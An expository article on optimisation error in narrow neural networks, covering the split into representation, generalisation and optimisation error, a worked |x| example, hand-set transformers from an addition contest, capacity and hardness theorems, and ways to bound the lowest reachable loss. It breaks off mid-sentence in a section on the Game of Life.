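# Optimisation error and the training of narrow neural networks

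## The three errors, with a worked example

A neural network's error has three parts. Optimisation error arises because training did not find the best setting of the network's adjustable numbers for the training data. Representation error is what would remain even at that setting, because the network is too small or has the wrong structure for the task. Generalisation error arises because the training data is a finite sample, and a setting that suits those examples usually suits new ones a little less well.

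The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Representation error calls for a larger network, and generalisation error calls for more data. If the problem is optimisation error, good settings exist at the present size, and another starting point or training procedure may reach them. A small network that performs badly is often too small, but small networks are also harder to train, and the two failures can look exactly alike from the outside.

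### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the results, usually adds another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the depth of a network is its number of layers.

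Width is the number of units in a layer. When the hidden layers differ in size, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the largest. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, width means the number of channels, and in a transformer, the kind behind language models, it means the hidden dimension. A narrow network has few units per layer for its task. There is no fixed threshold, because two units can be enough for one problem and far too few for another.

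The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between the predicted and correct values. Training loss is the average loss over the examples used to fit the model, and test loss is the expected loss on new examples from the same source.

Training usually means some form of gradient descent. The gradient collects the slopes of the training loss with respect to every weight, and each step moves the weights a little way downhill:

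$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla F(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $F$ for the training loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from one random example, or a small batch, instead of the whole training set. Both methods need a starting point, called the initialisation, which is normally a set of small random weights. The seed of the random number generator determines these weights, so "another seed" means another starting point.

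Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. This point may be a global minimum, where the loss is the lowest the network can reach, or a spurious local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though other weights would give a lower loss.

### Splitting the loss into three

The exact definitions use four functions. $E(f)$ is the test loss of a function $f$, and $E_n(f)$ is its training loss on $n$ examples.

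- $f^*$ is the best predictor of any kind. Its loss need not be zero, because the labels themselves may contain noise.
- $f_F$ has the lowest test loss among the functions that the network can compute. $F$ is the class of those functions, one for each setting of the weights.
- $f_n$ has the lowest training loss in the same class.
- $\tilde f$ is the function that training actually returns.

The quantity to explain is the excess loss $E(\tilde f) - E(f^*)$, the amount by which the trained network does worse than anything must. Subtracting and adding $E(f_F)$ and $E(f_n)$ gives

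$$E(\tilde f) - E(f^*) = [E(f_F) - E(f^*)] + [E(f_n) - E(f_F)] + [E(\tilde f) - E(f_n)].$$

The inner terms cancel in pairs, so the equation holds for every loss function and every training procedure. The brackets are, from left to right, the representation error, the generalisation error and the optimisation error. Representation error cannot be negative, because $f^*$ is the best possible function. Generalisation error cannot be negative either, because $f_F$ has the lowest test loss in the class. Optimisation error can be negative, and occasionally is, because $f_n$ minimises the training loss rather than the test loss.

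The equation was developed in two stages. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) traces the split into representation and generalisation error to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s. That version assumes that $f_n$ has been found. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) dropped this assumption. It let the training algorithm return any function whose training loss is within a tolerance $\rho$ of the minimum, and called the resulting extra term optimisation error.

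Bottou and Bousquet studied how best to use a limited amount of computing time, so in their setting a person chooses $\rho$. Nobody chooses it when a narrow network gets stuck, but the algebra is the same because it does not depend on why $\tilde f$ falls short. They also tabulated how each error typically responds to a larger class of functions. Representation error falls and generalisation error rises, but the entry for optimisation error is only dots. The question about narrow networks is, more or less, how optimisation error responds to the size of the network.

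The names used here come from *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019), which ties each error to a step in building a predictor: choosing a family of functions rich enough for the task, finding good parameters by minimising a loss, and applying the result to unseen data. Older texts such as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) use "approximation error" for representation error and "estimation error" for generalisation error.

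The value of the optimisation error depends on which loss is used to measure it. Bottou and Bousquet use test loss, as in the equation above. Jiao and colleagues use training loss, and define the error as $E_n(\tilde f)$ minus the lowest training loss in the class. Their definition turns the exact sum into an upper bound, in which the excess loss is at most the representation error, plus the optimisation error, plus twice the largest gap between training and test loss anywhere in the class. The two versions are usually close, and the training-loss version has the advantage that its first term, $E_n(\tilde f)$, can be observed directly. Much of the theory avoids the issue, and two of the three approaches that Jiao and colleagues review assume that the optimisation error is zero.

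### What the training loss shows

On the training data alone the split is simpler:

training loss = lowest training loss the network can reach + optimisation error

*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this form, with "expressive error" as the term for the reachable minimum. The form omits generalisation error because no new examples are involved. The training loss is therefore the obvious first thing to check when a small network performs poorly.

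In that setting, the training loss itself goes up as the network gets narrower. Zhang and colleagues report this from their own simulations and conclude that worse generalisation cannot fully explain it, so weaker representation, harder training or both must be involved. A regression experiment in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) shows roughly how large the effect is. The figures below are mean squared errors over five runs.

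| Hidden layers | Width 2, training | Width 2, test | Width 16, training | Width 16, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.80 | 10.82 | 2.02 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 12.51 | 13.56 | 0.35 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 20.23 | 20.78 | 0.06 | 4.21 |

With one hidden layer, the test error at width 2 is only about 1 above the training error, and the gap is larger at width 16. So the narrow network, if anything, generalises better here, and nearly all of its disadvantage is already present on the training data.

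In the column for width 2, training error doubles as the network goes from one hidden layer to four. Representation error should not rise like this, because an added layer of the same width can pass its inputs on unchanged (exactly with ReLU units, very nearly with smooth activations), so a deeper network can do at least about as well as a shallower one. More likely, the deeper network is harder to train. The standard deviation across the five runs also rises, from 2.43 to 9.83, which would be odd if every run ended at the network's best weights.

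Zhang and colleagues study a case where theory rules out representation error. Their networks have one hidden layer and are "narrow", meaning that the width is between $n/d$ and $n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of inputs. For smooth activations (not ReLU) and inputs from a continuous distribution, they prove that an even width of at least $2n/d$ is enough to fit every label exactly. With 1,000 examples of 50 inputs each, 40 hidden units are enough. Any training loss in such a network is therefore optimisation error. In their experiments on synthetic data, ordinary training failed at small widths, while their own procedure, which searches only a restricted subset of the same weights, reached a low loss.

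Pruning, which means deleting weights from a large trained network, provides similar evidence. Sun's survey reports that the small network left over often loses little accuracy if it keeps the weights it inherited, but often does much worse if it is trained from scratch. In these cases, good weights for the small network exist, and training from a random start doesn't find them. Sun notes exceptions, mostly where the pruning was mild. The analogy is also loose, because pruned networks are often sparse instead of narrow.

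Sun divides optimisation into convergence, speed and the quality of the final solution. If training fails to converge, the loss jumps about or blows up. If it is too slow, the loss is still falling when the computing time runs out. If the final solution is poor, the loss settles at too high a level and the gradient vanishes. Classical convergence theorems do not rule out this last failure. They guarantee only that the gradient goes to zero, not that training reaches a global minimum, and they assume conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet.

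### A network for |x|

A very small example makes all of this computable by hand. The input x is a single number, uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the correct output is |x|. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}(w_i x)$$

Training changes only the weights $w_i$. The output weights stay at 1 and there are no biases. Each $w_i$ starts close to zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The loss is the squared error. To begin with, gradient descent uses the exact average of this loss over all $x$, so there is no generalisation error.

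A unit with a positive weight outputs $w_i x$ when x is positive and zero when x is negative. A unit with a negative weight does the mirror image. Two slopes therefore describe the whole network: $a$, the sum of the positive weights, is its slope on the right, and $b$, the sum of the sizes of the negative weights, is its slope on the left. The target has $a = b = 1$. Since x² averages 1/3 over the interval, and each side holds half of the inputs, the loss is

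$$E = \frac{(1-a)^2}{6} + \frac{(1-b)^2}{6}.$$

A single unit can have a nonzero slope on only one side of zero. The best weight is 1 or −1, which fits one side perfectly and outputs zero on the other. The remaining loss of 1/6, about 0.167, is the representation error at width 1. Gradient descent reaches this minimum whether the weight starts positive or negative. With two units the representation error is zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

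In gradient descent at width 2, the gradient for a positive weight is $-(1-a)/3$, so every positive weight grows while $a$ is below 1. If $k$ weights are positive, each step multiplies the gap $1-a$ by $1 - k\eta/3$. With two positive weights and a step size of 0.3, the gap shrinks by a fifth per step and is about 0.00001 after 50 steps. The same holds for negative weights, which become more negative. No weight moves back towards zero, so none changes sign, and the signs at initialisation determine the outcome.

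If the two signs differ, both slopes go to 1 and the loss goes to zero. If they agree, which happens with probability 1/2, both units fit the same side with weights of about one half each, and the loss stops at 1/6. In Sun's terms, the problem is the quality of the solution, not the convergence or its speed.

That stopping point is a spurious local minimum, because a small change leaves both weights with the same sign and the network still outputs zero on the neglected side. Yet it is connected to the good solutions by a path along which the loss never rises. Shifting weight from one unit to the other while keeping the sum at 1 leaves the loss at exactly 1/6 until the shrinking weight passes zero and changes sign, after which the loss starts to fall. Gradient descent does not follow this path because the gradient is zero along the flat part. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent does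 not help either, because every example contributes a gradient of zero. On one side the predictions are already exact, and on the other both units output zero and have zero slope.

For any width $m \geq 2$, training fails only if all $m$ signs agree, which happens with probability $2 \cdot (1/2)^m = 2^{1-m}$. Each failure adds 1/6 to the error.

| Width | Representation error | Chance that training fails | Mean optimisation error |
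| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0 | 1/128 | 0.0013 |

The means describe no actual run, since a single run has an optimisation error of either zero or 1/6.

Networks of widths 2, 4 and 8 can compute exactly the same functions, those with any pair of non-negative slopes, so the extra units only make it less likely that one side starts without a unit. Researchers call a network over-parameterised when it has more units or weights than it needs to represent the target or fit the data. Many of their experiments, like this example, use one network, the teacher, to generate the labels and train another, the student, to reproduce them. Here the teacher is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a student of width 8 has six more units than it needs. In this example, restarts can replace width, because a single run at width 8 has exactly the same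 probability of failing as seven independent runs at width 2 have of all failing.

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, proved a bound of the same form for a more general setting. Their network has one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units, its output weights are random too, and each training example has only one non-zero input out of $d$. They divide the possible weights into basins. Within a basin, every local minimum is as good as the basin's best point. They show that the probability of a random start landing in a basin without a best-possible solution is at most $2d(3/4)^n$.

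The formula comes from requiring that, for each of the $d$ inputs and each of its two signs, some unit starts with the right input sign and the right output sign. Each unit does so with probability 1/4, so all $n$ miss with probability $(3/4)^n$. Fixing the output weights at 1 would raise a unit's chance to 1/2, which recovers $2^{1-m}$ for a single input. For 100 inputs, 35 units bring the bound below one per cent. Safran and Shamir stress that the result concerns the shape of the loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed, since it may move from one basin into another. They also point out that such data are rare in practice.

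Practical training can fail on |x| far more often than half the time. In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) trained ten-layer ReLU networks of width 2 to fit |x|, with biases, trainable output weights and inputs between −√3 and √3. About 90 per cent of the runs ended as a constant function equal to the mean of |x|. Three standard initialisation schemes and a range of optimisers, from plain stochastic gradient descent to second-order methods, made no difference. The representation error is zero because the first layer can compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the later layers can copy them, since neither is negative. The loss of a collapsed run is the variance of |x|, which is 0.25 on that interval, and all of it is optimisation error.

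Bias is the error of the average prediction across a population of trained networks, and variance is the scatter of their predictions around that average. Brown and Ali show that this split is different from the one between representation and generalisation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* nevertheless gives "bias" and "variance" as the statisticians' names for those two errors, and many texts repeat this.

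At width 2, over many seeds, the slope on each side is 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is 3/4. That gives a bias of 1/48, or 0.021, and a variance of 1/16, or 0.0625. They add up to the 0.083 in the table, even though the representation and generalisation errors are both zero. Someone who used bias to measure representation error would wrongly conclude that two units are too few to represent |x|. The bias-variance split also fails for some losses, including the count of misclassified examples, whereas the three-error split holds for all losses.

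### Two networks with the same loss

Real data are noisy and finite, so suppose next that the labels are |x| plus random noise of variance 0.25, and that there are 100 training examples. Even the best predictor now has a test loss of 0.25. There is also generalisation error, because the noise disturbs the fitted slopes. About 50 examples fall on each side of zero, with x² averaging 1/3, so the variance of each fitted slope is roughly 0.25/(50/3) = 0.015. A slope that is off by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/6$ to the test loss, so each fitted slope adds about 0.0025 on average.

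| | Width 1 | Width 2, stuck | Width 2, successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation error | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalisation error | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Optimisation error | 0 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Excess test loss | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| Training loss | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.245 |

These figures are averages over many possible sets of 100 examples. The generalisation error of the stuck network is 0.005 rather than 0.0025 because the definition refers to $f_n$, the best fit available at width 2, which has two slopes to estimate. The stuck run estimated only one, so it has no error from noise in the other slope, and its optimisation error is slightly below 1/6. If we measure the shortfall on training loss, as Jiao and colleagues do, it is 0.169 instead of 0.164, because fitting the second slope would also have fitted a little of the noise and lowered the training loss further.

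The width-1 network and the stuck width-2 network have the same excess loss, but the width-1 network has done as well as it can, while the width-2 network could do more than thirty times better. If both fit the same side and train on the same examples, they compute the same function, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. Both have zero gradient, and no small change to the weights would improve either one. More data would not distinguish them either, because 10,000 examples would shrink their generalisation errors a hundredfold but leave both with an excess loss of 0.167.

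Restarting does separate them. At width 1, every new seed gives a training loss of about 0.41, a little higher or lower depending on which side the unit fits. At width 2, half of the new seeds give a loss of about 0.245. One such run proves that the earlier result was optimisation error. The opposite conclusion is weaker, because a series of failures may be bad luck. In this example, the probability that ten runs at width 2 all get stuck is less than one in a thousand, but for a real network nobody knows that probability in advance.

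Dommel and Wegner (2025) made a comparison of this kind at width 2 in *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks*. Their target function is the squared distance of a two-dimensional input from the centre of a disc. A theorem shows that no ReLU network of width 2, however deep, can bring the largest error on the disc below 1/16. Their best runs reached about 1/8, which a constant output of 1/8 also achieves, and the pictures in the paper suggest that no network of width 2 does better. If so, the theorem's bound is lower than the best achievable error, and the gap between 1/16 and 1/8 is not optimisation error.

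Comparing runs gives firmer evidence of optimisation error. Dommel and Wegner trained ten networks at each depth on the same data, using mean squared error as the loss. With one hidden layer, one run finished at 0.0036 and another at 0.0045. Since the architecture and data were identical, at least 0.0009 of the higher figure is optimisation error, whatever the true minimum is. Of the three runs they describe in detail, only the one at 0.0036 still had both units active at the end. At depth 8, one run finished at 0.0052, slightly worse than the constant function 1/8. A deeper network of the same width can copy the shallow solution through its extra layers, so at least 0.0016 of that loss is also optimisation error.

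## Finding the lowest loss a narrow network can reach

The training loss at the end of a run is easy to measure, but working out how much of it is optimisation error also requires knowing the lowest training loss that the network can reach, written $L^*$ below.

The exact value is rarely available, but a bound may be enough. Every particular setting of the weights has a training loss of at least $L^*$, wherever the setting came from. So if someone produces weights with loss $L_0$, and the training run ended at $L$, then

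$$\text{optimisation error} = L - L^* \geq L - L_0.$$

Finding one set of weights with a lower loss than the trained network is enough to prove that training fell short. Proving that training got close to $L^*$ requires a lower bound on $L^*$, which is much harder to get because it must hold for every possible setting of the weights.

### Setting the weights by hand

When a task follows a known rule, a person can sometimes write down weights that implement it, as with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for |x|. The largest collection of such attempts on a single task is probably AdderBoard, a 2026 contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. Its maintainer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had asked two coding agents to train a small transformer to do this. One produced a model with 6,080 parameters and the other a model with 1,644, and other people soon built far smaller ones.

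An entry must get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random additions right. It must contain a self-attention layer, in which each position in the sequence takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. It must also produce the answer one digit at a time, reading each new digit back in as input. The program around the network may contain nothing specific to addition. Entrants can train the weights with any general-purpose algorithm or set them by hand, and the contest ranks the two groups separately. In April 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62.

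Smaller models exist outside that list. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained one with 57 parameters, and Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a hand-set model with 5. An AI agent designed the 5-parameter model in eight minutes from the rules alone, and it got all 10,010 of the contest's test additions right on each of three random seeds. Ganesan has submitted it to the contest.

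The 5-parameter model's input is the first number's ten digits, starting from the units, then a zero, then the second number's ten digits and another zero. The output digits follow. Matching digits are therefore 11 places apart, and the output digit for each column comes another 11 places later. To align the digits, the model marks positions with a wave that has a period of 11, so all the digits of a column share the same phase. One attention head attends one phase ahead of the latest digit, and so averages the two digits that the network has to add next.

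For the carry, a second head looks at the column just finished. Let $s$ be the sum of that column's two input digits and $o$ the output digit it produced. The head yields $(s-o)/3$. If the column produced no carry, $o$ equals $s$ or $s+1$, so $s-o$ is 0 or −1. If it did produce a carry, $o$ is ten lower, so $s-o$ is 10 or 9. A steep step function with its threshold at 4.5 separates the two cases and outputs a carry $c$ of 0 or 1. The score for each candidate digit $k$ is then

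$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}(a+b+c-k)\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the digits of the new column. The cosine repeats every ten units, so the best score always goes to the last digit of $a+b+c$, and the network needs no separate step for subtracting ten.

To add 47 and 85, the network starts with the units, where 7 + 5 = 12, and outputs 2. In the next column, $s-o$ is 12 − 2 = 10, which means a carry, so 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and the network outputs 3. In the last column, $s-o$ is (4 + 8) − 3 = 9, which also means a carry, so 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the network outputs 1. The digits come out in reverse order, so the answer is 132.

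*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by the builder of a 36-parameter entry, describes a different hand-set design with no explicit carry. Its attention weights shrink tenfold per position, so attention adds the digits weighted by place value and a single unit holds the whole sum. The network then writes the answer from the most significant digit down, each time picking the digit that best matches what is left of the sum. The unit must hold 11 decimal digits, more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store, so the network runs in double precision.

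Such a construction bounds the loss only for the measure and the network it was built for. The cosine scores above show why the measure matters. Transformers are usually trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Because the scores lie between −1 and 1, the right digit gets a probability of only about 0.21, which is a loss of 1.54 per digit. Guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of 2.30. The 5-parameter network therefore has a poor training loss even though it makes no errors. Multiplying all the scores by 100 lowers the loss to about 0.00000001, and larger factors bring it closer to zero without ever reaching it. Anyone who uses hand-set weights as a benchmark should therefore rescale them and evaluate them with the same loss as the training run.

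The network also matters, so the gap between 10 and 62 parameters only suggests that more parameters are needed when the weights must be found by gradient descent. The two entries use different position signals and different rules about which weights must be equal, and the weights of one do not fit into the other. The 10-parameter entry shows what its own architecture can do, but not that the 62-parameter architecture could do the same with 52 fewer parameters.

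The contest also counts only unique parameters, so a number that fills twenty places in the weight matrices counts once. Fixed position signals are not counted. The 36-parameter network would have 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counted, and its builder lists further conventions that would reduce the count to about 12. Under the rules of a similar contest, Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters and most stored constants also count. In a later session, Ganesan's agents reduced their count to one by moving four weights into the program code as constants, but a stricter count returned it to five.

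There is almost no gap in width. The 10-parameter network has a hidden dimension of 2 and the 62-parameter one has 3, while the 36-parameter hand-set network needs 5. AdderBoard therefore provides little evidence about whether narrow transformers are hard to train. A better test, which the rules don't require, would be to train the hand-set network itself, with the same free parameters, from many random starts.

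The builder of the 36-parameter network doubts that training could find its weights, because the very large output scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* estimates that about ten parameters should in theory be enough for its design, but notes that weights in ratios such as 0.01:0.1:1 are hard to learn and that ReLU units may stop responding.

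The PARITY function reports whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, so flipping any one bit always changes the answer. A transformer can represent this function, but *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings where no single flip changes its output. The paper concludes that PARITY is unlearnable at such lengths, and its experiments found a similar insensitivity in trained transformers.

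Setting weights by hand only works for tasks with a known rule, such as addition or the Game of Life. It also used to require an expert's time, but the labour is getting cheaper. The agent run that produced the 5-parameter adder cost $1.05, and Papailiopoulos (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Micromachines* that AI agents can write small modules, including a calculator, directly into weights that attach to a frozen language model.

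### Capacity theorems

Most data sets do not follow a rule that anyone can write down, but a capacity theorem can still establish that $L^*$ is zero by guaranteeing that a network of a certain size can fit any labels. For example, by the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues, a width $m$ of $2n/d$ is enough for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs.

The formula comes from counting equations and unknowns. Fitting $n$ labels means satisfying $n$ equations, and the hidden layer has $md$ weights, so the two numbers match at $m = n/d$. Nonlinear equations can lack a solution even when there are more unknowns than equations, so the proof also has to show that changing the weights can move the outputs in every direction.

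The construction starts by giving half of the hidden units random weights. The other half copy their input weights but have the opposite output weights, so the network outputs exactly zero on every example. The Jacobian, the matrix describing how the $n$ outputs respond to small changes in the hidden weights, has full rank with probability one. By the inverse function theorem, tiny changes in the hidden weights can therefore move the vector of outputs a tiny distance in any direction, including straight towards the labels. If the outputs reach one thousandth of every label, for example, multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 gives the labels exactly.

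The factor of 2 comes from the mirrored start. Paired units begin with the same input weights, so their Jacobian columns differ only in sign, and only half of the $md$ weights provide independent directions. The condition therefore becomes $md/2 \geq n$.

The theorem does not cover ReLU units, but an older result does. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, proved that about $4n/d$ units are enough. They pass a flat surface through $d$ of the examples and use four ReLU units to build a function that is linear in a thin strip around that surface and zero elsewhere. The linear part has $d$ adjustable slopes, enough to fit the $d$ labels, and the strip is thin enough to exclude all other examples. Repeating this for each group of $d$ examples fits all of them.

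For the earlier case of 1,000 examples with 50 inputs each, the widths compare as follows.

| Condition | Formula | Width needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable hidden weights stay fixed, only output weights train | $n$ | 1,000 |
| All weights adjustable, ReLU | $4n/d$ | 80 |
| All weights adjustable, smooth activation | $2n/d$ | 40 |
| As many weights as examples | $n/(d+1)$ | about 20 |

Below the last line the network has fewer weights than there are equations, so almost no set of arbitrary real-valued labels can be fitted exactly and $L^*$ is above zero. Labels that follow a simple rule are an exception, since two units fit |x| on any number of examples. The theorems are also of little use when each example has few inputs, because with $d = 1$ the smooth version requires $2n$ units, which is too many for a narrow network.

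The theorem establishes only the value of $L^*$ on the training set; it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the fit. Zhang and colleagues prove that there are no bad stopping points in a small region around the mirrored start, as long as no output weight is zero. But ordinary training can leave that region, and often does in a narrow network. It may then get stuck where the Jacobian has lost rank. The weights that the proof constructs may also be enormous, and a perfect fit to noisy labels is usually undesirable for predicting new data.

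Minimum-width theorems sound similar but concern a different question. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, define the minimum width as the smallest width at which networks with enough layers can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. This width depends on the number of inputs $d_x$, the number of outputs $d_y$ and the activation, not on the number of examples.

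For ReLU networks, Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Hanin and Sellke that the minimum width is between $d_x + 1$ and $d_x + d_y$. With one output, these bounds are equal, so the minimum width for a network with 50 inputs is 51. Yang and colleagues extend the same range to several similar activations, such as leaky ReLU and softplus. For any activation, the width must be at least the larger of $d_x$ and $d_y$.

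At or above the minimum width, good weights exist at some depth, but that depth may be far greater than the network's, so the theorem gives no bound on $L^*$ for a network of fixed depth. Below the minimum, there is some continuous function that the network cannot approximate, though not necessarily the one in the data. For instance, a ReLU network no wider than its number of inputs cannot produce a closed contour, which is a loop of inputs with the same output surrounded by different values. The squared distance that Dommel and Wegner tried to fit with two inputs and a width of 2 has circles as its contours, so it needs a width of 3. By contrast, a single unit can fit a slanted plane, which has no closed contours.

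The |x| example shows that minimum width has little to do with whether training succeeds. The minimum is 2 for one input and one output, and at that width Lu and colleagues saw about 90 per cent of their ten-layer networks collapse.

### Computing the optimum exactly

For very small ReLU networks, a computer can find $L^*$ itself. Training is difficult because of the kink in the ReLU. Each unit is either on or off for each example, and the loss has a different formula for every combination. Once we fix which units are on for which examples, the output is linear in the hidden weights. The size of each output weight can be absorbed into the hidden weights, leaving only its sign to choose. Minimising the squared error is then a convex problem, which has no spurious local minima and can be solved with standard software. Solving it for every on-off pattern and choice of signs, then keeping the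 lowest loss, gives the global minimum.

The hand calculation for |x| applied this method at width 2, where the three combinations of signs have best losses of 1/6, 0 and 1/6.

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm based on this idea for networks with one hidden layer. Its running time is polynomial in the number of examples if the number of inputs and the width are fixed, but both appear in the exponent. With 100 examples of a single input, a unit with a bias has 200 possible patterns. Two units and their output signs give at most 160,000 small convex problems, which a computer can solve in minutes. With ten inputs instead of one, a single unit has about 35 trillion patterns.

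A mixed-integer solver can avoid listing every on-off pattern. It treats each on-off choice as a variable that is 0 or 1 and rules out large groups of patterns at once. Even if it runs out of time, it returns the best weights found so far and a lower bound on the loss that any weights of the allowed size can reach. The lower bound is the more valuable result here because ordinary training doesn't provide one.

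Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, removed the search over combinations. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, they rewrote training as a convex problem. This problem contains a pair of weight vectors for every pattern a single unit can have, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Its solution is the exact optimum for the network, but only if the network is wide enough, and the width required can be as large as the number of examples plus one.

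That condition excludes most narrow networks, since a cap on the number of non-zero vectors would make the problem non-convex again. But a narrow network is a wide one with some units missing, so the convex optimum is a lower bound on the penalised loss at any smaller width. If the convex solution needs no more units than the narrow network has, it is also the narrow network's optimum. The bound holds only if the problem includes every pattern, and in practice people often use only a random sample of them.

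### What the hardness results mean

Nobody has a fast exact method for all narrow networks, and there are good reasons why. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1992) studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They showed that deciding whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly is NP-complete. An algorithm that always decides this in polynomial time would therefore prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

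The core of the proof uses the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether people can be split between two rooms so that no group on a given list ends up entirely in one room. The network has one input per person, and its output unit is on only if both hidden units are. The all-zero input has label 1, each person alone has label 0, and each group (an input with a 1 for every member) has label 1. Each person's input must therefore turn off at least one hidden unit, which assigns that person to a room. If every member of a group turned off the same unit, the group's input, as the sum of theirs, would put that unit even further below its threshold, and the group would get the wrong label. So weights that fit the examples give a valid split, and a valid split is easy to turn back into weights.

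Later work proved similar results for ReLU networks. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2021), Goel, Klivans and colleagues proved that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit. With two or more units, it remains hard even when some network of that size fits the data perfectly, so there is no representation error and the only difficulty is finding the weights. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), Froese and Hertrich showed that training is NP-hard even with only two input dimensions if the number of hidden units can grow.

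The hardness results depend on the restriction to few units. With as many hidden units as examples, one can choose hidden weights so that solving a set of linear equations gives output weights that fit any labels. To that extent, theory supports the view that narrow networks are harder to optimise. But these are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method that succeeds on every data set, and the data sets in the proofs encode puzzles. Ordinary data may be much easier, and a particular problem with 100 examples may be solvable by brute force. The theorems also apply equally to all algorithms, so they cannot explain why gradient descent fails with one random seed and succeeds with another.

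A perfect fit is easy to verify by loading the weights and checking the labels. But because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, there is in general no short proof that a perfect fit is impossible, unless NP = coNP, which is widely believed to be false. So it is normal for someone with a small network to find proof of optimisation error but never proof that there is none.

### When no bound is available

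For most real networks, there is no hand-set solution or applicable theorem, and the lowest loss cannot feasibly be computed exactly. The best loss anyone has reached with that architecture can then serve as $L_0$, as in the comparison of Dommel and Wegner's runs. It may come from any seed, optimiser or step size.

The weights can also come from a larger network. In AdderBoard's trained category, one 275-parameter entry was made by truncating the weight matrices of a 311-parameter network. It still gets 99.98 per cent of additions right, so weights that good exist at 275 parameters, whether or not training from scratch would find them. Another entrant later reached 99.95 per cent with 262 parameters. Training for a few more steps after truncation cannot make the result worse if the best weights seen are kept.

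The comparison is valid only if the shrunken network has exactly the same architecture as the network being diagnosed, including which weights are tied. Both losses must also be computed on the same training examples, and both must either include or exclude penalties such as weight decay.

Examples with identical inputs but different labels sometimes give a lower bound on the loss that is easy to compute. No network of any width can fit them all, and with squared error, training cannot remove the loss due to the spread of those labels around their mean. If the best run is already close to this bound, there is little optimisation error left to find. If it isn't, and every seed ends at the same loss, the more likely explanation is that the network is too small, though all the runs could have got stuck in the same way.

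## Measuring how far training falls short

Six tests, listed roughly in order of the computation they need, help to estimate a network's optimisation error in the training-loss sense that Jiao and colleagues use. All of them need the loss of the final weights on the whole training set. Training software usually prints a running average over many batches, each computed with slightly different weights, so it is better to compute the loss again after training ends.

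### Comparing with the best known loss

The easiest comparison is between a network's training loss and that of the best constant prediction. Any network with an output bias can make this prediction by setting the other weights of its last layer to zero, so its lowest possible training loss is no higher. A trained network with a higher loss than the best constant must therefore have some optimisation error. For yes-or-no labels and cross-entropy, the best constant has a loss of at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

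Such failures occurred when Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained small convolutional networks to predict Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. On every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. In some runs, the trained network predicted that every cell would be dead, with a loss well over 1.

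Their smallest network allows a much sharper comparison, because Springer and Kenyon found an exact solution for it by hand. It has 25 weights, counting biases: two units that each look at a 3 × 3 patch of cells, one unit that combines them, and an output unit that turns the result into a probability. The same weights apply at every cell. If $N$ is the number of live neighbours, and $c$ is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the hand-set units compute

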